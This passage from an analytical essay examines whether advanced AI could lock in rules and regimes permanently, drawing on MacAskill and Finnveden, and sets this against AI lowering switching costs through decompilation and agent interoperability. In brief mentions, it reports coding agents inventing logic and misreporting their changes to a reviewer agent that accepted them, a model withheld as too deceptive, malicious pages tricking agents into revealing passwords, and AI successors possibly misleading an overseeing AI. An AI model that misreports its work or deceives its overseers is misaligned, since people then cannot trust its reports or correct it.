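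Finnveden and colleagues also describe how AI could keep a set of rules in force. Suppose that one country or alliance has become much more powerful than all others and wants to make its constitution permanent. In MacAskill's summary, it would take four steps:

1. It trains an AI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. It gives that AI the means of enforcement. The AI could run the country, or every police and military robot could be designed to obey the constitution and to stop people from building robots that don't.
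3. It stores copies of the AI's weights in several places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original from time to time to check that the AIs doing the enforcing still have the same goal after years of learning.

The fourth step has no real precedent. MacAskill compares it to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American Constitution means, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court. It could also prevent drift, in which a rule stays formally in place but loses its effect. The people who wrote a compute threshold may be dead or out of office when training methods that need less compute make it useless, but a stored AI that understood the threshold's purpose could work out what should replace it. Two countries could also use AI to enforce a treaty if each could verify that the other's police and military AIs were loyal to the treaty. Verifying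 this would require much better methods of reading an AI's goals from its weights.

OpenAI's decision in September to withhold a model it found too deceptive suggests that developers cannot yet complete even the first step reliably. The second step requires something close to a monopoly on force, which would be harder to obtain if other groups were running capable open-weight models. A stored original would also have information only about the world up to its training, so someone would have to tell it about later changes and could mislead it. The argument shows that near-permanent enforcement may become possible, but gives little indication of how likely that is.

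### How a short hold on power could lengthen

MacAskill's broader argument is that values and regimes have changed so much because rulers die, can't determine the values of the next generation, and can't build institutions that stay loyal to them. He thinks advanced AI could remove all these limits. If Stalin had been able to train an AI that closely imitated him, he could have staffed the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. People might also choose the values of the AIs they create, and eventually edit their own values.

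AI could also reduce the shocks that have brought down past regimes. A government with excellent forecasts would make fewer mistakes, and new inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power once there was little left to invent. Foreign rivals might disappear, or defence might become so much easier than attack that borders stopped changing.

There is good reason to doubt that any one group could lock in its values while it still has serious rivals, because a group that froze its values would probably lose to groups that kept adapting. This objection is weaker if a single power dominates the world, or if even a country that had fallen behind could defend itself, which are the cases MacAskill has in mind.

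A ruler would not need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who can be fairly sure of keeping power for ten years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, then use those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has the means to make a regime permanent.

Suppose each extension of the leaders' power succeeds 90% of the time. If the periods last 10, 20, 40 and 80 years, the leaders have a 66% chance of holding power for all 150 years (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). If they could secure only ten years at a time, the chance would be 21% (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21). Even with doubling periods, the chance keeps falling, to 35% after ten periods. For their hold on power to have a good chance of lasting indefinitely, the risk of failure must also shrink from one period to the next. If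 it starts at 10% and halves each time, the chance of never failing is about 81%.

Few institutions have come near this. Even long-surviving New Deal agencies kept closing at about 1% a year, and at that rate half would be gone within another 70 years. MacAskill's case therefore depends on AI reducing the risk much further than any past technology has, rather than on a trend already under way.

### Cheaper ways to leave a standard

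The evidence that AI weakens lock-in is more concrete. In October 2026 decomp.dev, a website for hobbyists who rebuild the source code of video games, announced that it was shutting down. Companies sell games as machine code, which computers can run but people can hardly read, and turning it back into source code used to take a team of volunteers years. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that recent models had made the work trivially easy. AI-written clones of Adobe's and Microsoft's office and design software appeared in the same week. They mostly work, though their legal status is unclear.

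Heumann (2026), in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, describes working on one such project. In the first month, three AI agents rebuilt about 80% of a commercial shooting game while a fourth reviewed their work. The game started up and loaded its maps. The code was very readable, but the agents had invented some of the game's logic and left out other parts. The reviewer missed many of these errors, partly because it accepted the other agents' comments justifying their changes. The team concluded that it needed to check each rebuilt function against the original automatically. By October, the rebuilt code matched 83% of the 2009 game's functions byte for byte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*.

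The same mistake could occur with the stored constitution. An original AI reloaded to judge its successors might have to rely on their explanations of what they had done, as Heumann's reviewer did. A far more capable AI might be harder to fool, but its successors would also be more capable.

TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* attributes the recent successes to this kind of pass-or-fail check, better tools, and the five or six years that volunteers had already spent on many of the games. The method extends to any older program whose output engineers can compare with its replacement's, including the software that banks run on mainframes. Such systems are a classic case of lock-in because replacing them has been laborious and risky.

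AI can also connect two systems without rewriting either. Marro and Torr (2025) point out in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* that AI agents can translate between data formats and use the buttons and forms that websites provide for people. A company therefore can't keep rivals' software out just by refusing to offer a technical connection. On WebArena, a test of tasks on websites, the best score rose from about 9% in March 2023 to 72% in January 2026, compared with 78% for people. However, many websites' legal terms still forbid automated access, and a malicious page can trick an agent into revealing passwords.

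Rewriting and translation reduce different parts of the cost of leaving a standard. In the earlier example, reporting format A was worth 10 on its own merits and another 20 because of its 200 users, so a new format, C, had to be worth more than 30 plus the cost of moving. Suppose moving costs 15, with 10 for converting software and records and 5 for checking for errors.

| Situation | Network benefit lost | Converting | Checking | C must be worth more than |
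|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 20 | 10 | 5 | 45 |
| AI does most of the conversion | 20 | 1 | 5 | 36 |
| AI also translates A's reports, preserving 90% of the network benefit | 2 | 1 | 5 | 18 |
| An automatic test also replaces the checking | 2 | 1 | 0 | 13 |

Easy conversion lowers the bar for replacing a standard by 9, and good translation lowers it by another 18. A standard that people use mainly because others do will therefore keep most of its protection until translation works well. A standard will lose its protection sooner if people use it mainly because replacing their own software is tedious.

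Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that AI is making work much cheaper to do but is not reducing the cost of verifying it as much, because verification takes human time and experience. They warn that using AI to check AI can create false confidence if both have the same blind spots. If they are right, AI will weaken lock-in most where people can easily check the result of a switch. A rebuilt game is unusually easy to check because it can be compared with the original. A new test for dangerous AI abilities has no such original, so an organisation that switched to it would need another way to find out whether it worked.

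The table also omits legal constraints. If a regulator accepted only format A and fined users of C the equivalent of 50, C would have to be worth more than 63 even in the last row. Better software doesn't reduce the fine, though it may make evasion easier. It also doesn't shorten the training that a human skill requires. However, if AI takes over the task, people no longer need the skill. For example, a keyboard layout that survived a century of better alternatives could disappear because people have stopped typing.

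The savings in actual migrations are uneven. The industry blog SaaStr describes a move off the marketing system Marketo in which an AI agent did most of the work in an hour for about $14, but the move took a week because Marketo limited how fast data could be exported. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites an estimate that moving more AI usage to open models would be worth about $25 billion a year, which suggests that many customers pay a premium for reliability and to avoid the trouble of switching. But it reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek.

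A firm that builds its own software with AI depends less on the seller of a finished program and more on the suppliers of models and computing. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) presents this as an improvement, since several suppliers offer similar services and the firm keeps its code. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) raises more concern, using the term "software production lock-in" for firms whose way of making software depends on particular models and tools. A firm tied to one model may also be tied to its developer's safeguards, whether good or bad.

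Easier rewriting can therefore help or harm safety. An agent could have found and removed the export-grade encryption that server operators neglected for 15 years. It could also remove a safeguard from a program because a user finds it inconvenient. A regulator will find it easier to move every developer to a better reporting format, but a developer will also find it easier to leave a good one. When switching is easier, any standard is less likely to survive through inertia, so its survival depends more on whether somebody with authority still wants it.

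### New actors and old norms

The closure of decomp.dev also shows how a norm can fail when newcomers don't need it. Volunteers had shared their unfinished code because rebuilding a game took many people with different skills. Once AI could do the work, others began to take that code, have AI finish it, and release the result without contributing anything back. The site had displayed each project's progress as a percentage to keep volunteers motivated, but people could now pay for AI to raise the figure. The site's administrator called the result "a hollow numbers game". The site could have kept publishing the percentages, but they no longer measured what they were meant to.

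This account covers one hobby community and comes from an administrator who disliked the change. Still, many norms among AI developers depend on a similar need. A company publishes a system card partly because it wants to keep the goodwill of researchers, customers and officials. A government-run project that did not need their goodwill would have less reason to publish one, and a state law aimed at companies with more than $500 million in revenue might not apply to it.

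AI could weaken existing laws in less obvious ways. Some laws survive because nobody remembers them, and they would be less secure if any company could have an AI agent search the statute book for rules that cost it money. Legislators would still have to find time to repeal those rules, which would slow the process. Safety laws might also lose the support of compliance staff and outside evaluators if AI replaced those workers. But AI would also make compliance cheaper, giving companies less reason to attack the laws. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

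The speed of progress also matters. If AI compressed ten years of technical progress into one, a law reviewed every five years would have to cover 50 years' worth of technical change between reviews. Few rules about a fast-moving technology have stayed effective for 50 years without revision. The political arrangements under which people make rules might change more slowly, but MacAskill expects rapid progress to put them under pressure too, because it could leave one country or company far ahead of the rest.

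### Which rules would reach the next period

Even if advanced AI could enforce rules permanently, the rules it enforced might not be the ones people are writing now. MacAskill's clearest example of a link between the periods is the American Constitution, whose framers' liberal values have lasted for more than 250 years in modified but recognisable form. If America developed superintelligence first and built AI-enforced institutions on those values, the framers would have shaped the very long-term future in roughly the way they wanted.

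For that to happen, those values must survive until then, the United States must be in the lead, and someone must decide to build the values into AI. If each condition had a 50% chance, given the ones before, the chance of all three would be about 13%. A broad value is also more likely to meet these conditions than a specific rule. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations could not reach the next period "in modified but recognisable form" and still be useful, because it is only a number, and that number is already out of date.

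In another essay, *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill says that the developers of a superintelligence would have to decide whom it obeys or what constitution it follows. He thinks the most obvious arrangement would give the final say to the project's governing board, whether a company, a country or a group of countries ran the project. If the AI then gave its owners overwhelming power, the board's rules could become something like a constitution for the world.

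On this account, those in charge would probably renegotiate most of today's safety rules before any AI enforced them. The arrangements most likely to persist would be those that decide who is in charge, such as a company's voting rights or the powers of a body like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Safety laws could still influence the outcome by determining which developers are still competing and whether officials have access to their models. But the argument depends on one project gaining a decisive lead. If several developers stayed level, none of their boards could impose its own rules, and existing laws and treaties would be a more natural starting point for negotiations.

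If negotiators had only a few months to agree on rules for superintelligence, they might also copy existing definitions, as California and New York did with the revoked order's compute threshold. A slower approach, such as the delay to 2040 that Plan A recommends, would give them more time to write new ones.

MacAskill uses the Outer Space Treaty to show how much a neglected phrase might come to matter. The treaty refers repeatedly to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", as if everything beyond the Moon were an afterthought, though the rest of the solar system holds vastly more resources. He suggests adding a clause to new space laws that would make claims outside the solar system conditional on international agreement. Such a clause might meet little resistance now, because hardly anyone expects it to apply soon. But it would also be a weak commitment, because, like the 14-day embryo limit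 before 2016, it would burden nobody until the technology arrived. Its survival until then would be little evidence that powerful countries would obey it.

### Effects that wash out and rules that expire

MacAskill wrote his account of path dependence to answer the objection that the effects of present actions "wash out" over very long periods. According to this objection, later events will overwhelm the effects of any law or institution people create now, and preventing human extinction is the exception because extinction can't be undone.

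He replies that extinction is less of an exception than it seems. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if all life on Earth ended, he thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the cosmos. So preventing extinction would mostly affect who lives here rather than whether anyone does. Preventing an AI takeover is similar, because a civilisation of AIs would probably carry on afterwards. People who want to prevent a takeover because they prefer a human future must already believe that present events can predictably make the distant future better or worse.

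His other reply is that a turbulent past doesn't guarantee a turbulent future. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always ends up in one slot. This comparison shows only that settling down is possible. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future might be, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover, but this figure is a personal judgment. The first reply is stronger, but it works only against people who accept those priorities. Someone who thinks that nothing people do now has predictable effects in a million years could reject all of them.

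The dispute also matters less to someone drafting an AI law than its scale suggests. Close state referendums still affect policy a century later, so effects don't always disappear over the periods legislators care about. MacAskill is mainly concerned with whether values persist, which he considers much more important than whether a particular regime does. His argument therefore gives little reason to expect any given safety law to last.

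In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire unless legislators renew them. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued that every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". MacAskill thinks the case for expiry dates is strongest where people do not yet know enough to decide well, for instance on what rights AIs should have or how to govern an international project to build AGI.

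His main precedent is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements. They started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these took effect four years later. The interim status helped persuade other countries to join a project that America might otherwise have dominated for good.

Since AI may speed up history, MacAskill suggests that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a number of years. Suppose that a law lapses once the world's AI systems have done a total of 31 times as much computation as they did in the law's first year. The law would last 31 years if the yearly amount stayed constant, but only five if it doubled every year (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31). The law would expire sooner if computation grew faster but, like a compute threshold, this limit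 would not adjust for more efficient methods.

Expiry dates can also end good rules. An ordinary law stays in force until somebody repeals it, whereas a law with an expiry date ends unless somebody renews it. If a law comes up for renewal every 20 years and has a 90% chance of passing each time, it has a 66% chance of surviving the four votes needed to last a century. By comparison, nearly 80% of the state policies that narrowly passed a referendum were in effect a century later. A safety rule might also come up for renewal during a race between companies or countries, when its supporters are weakest.

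Calling a rule temporary doesn't ensure that it will end, either, as the Biden order's interim threshold shows. A renewal clause also works only if the people in power hold the vote and respect the result, which is least certain if a small group has gained control of much stronger AI. Where a lapse would be dangerous, legislators could require a review by a fixed date but keep the rule in force until they agree on a replacement. A deadlocked vote then wouldn't end the rule, but anyone who benefits from an outdated version could keep it by blocking the replacement.
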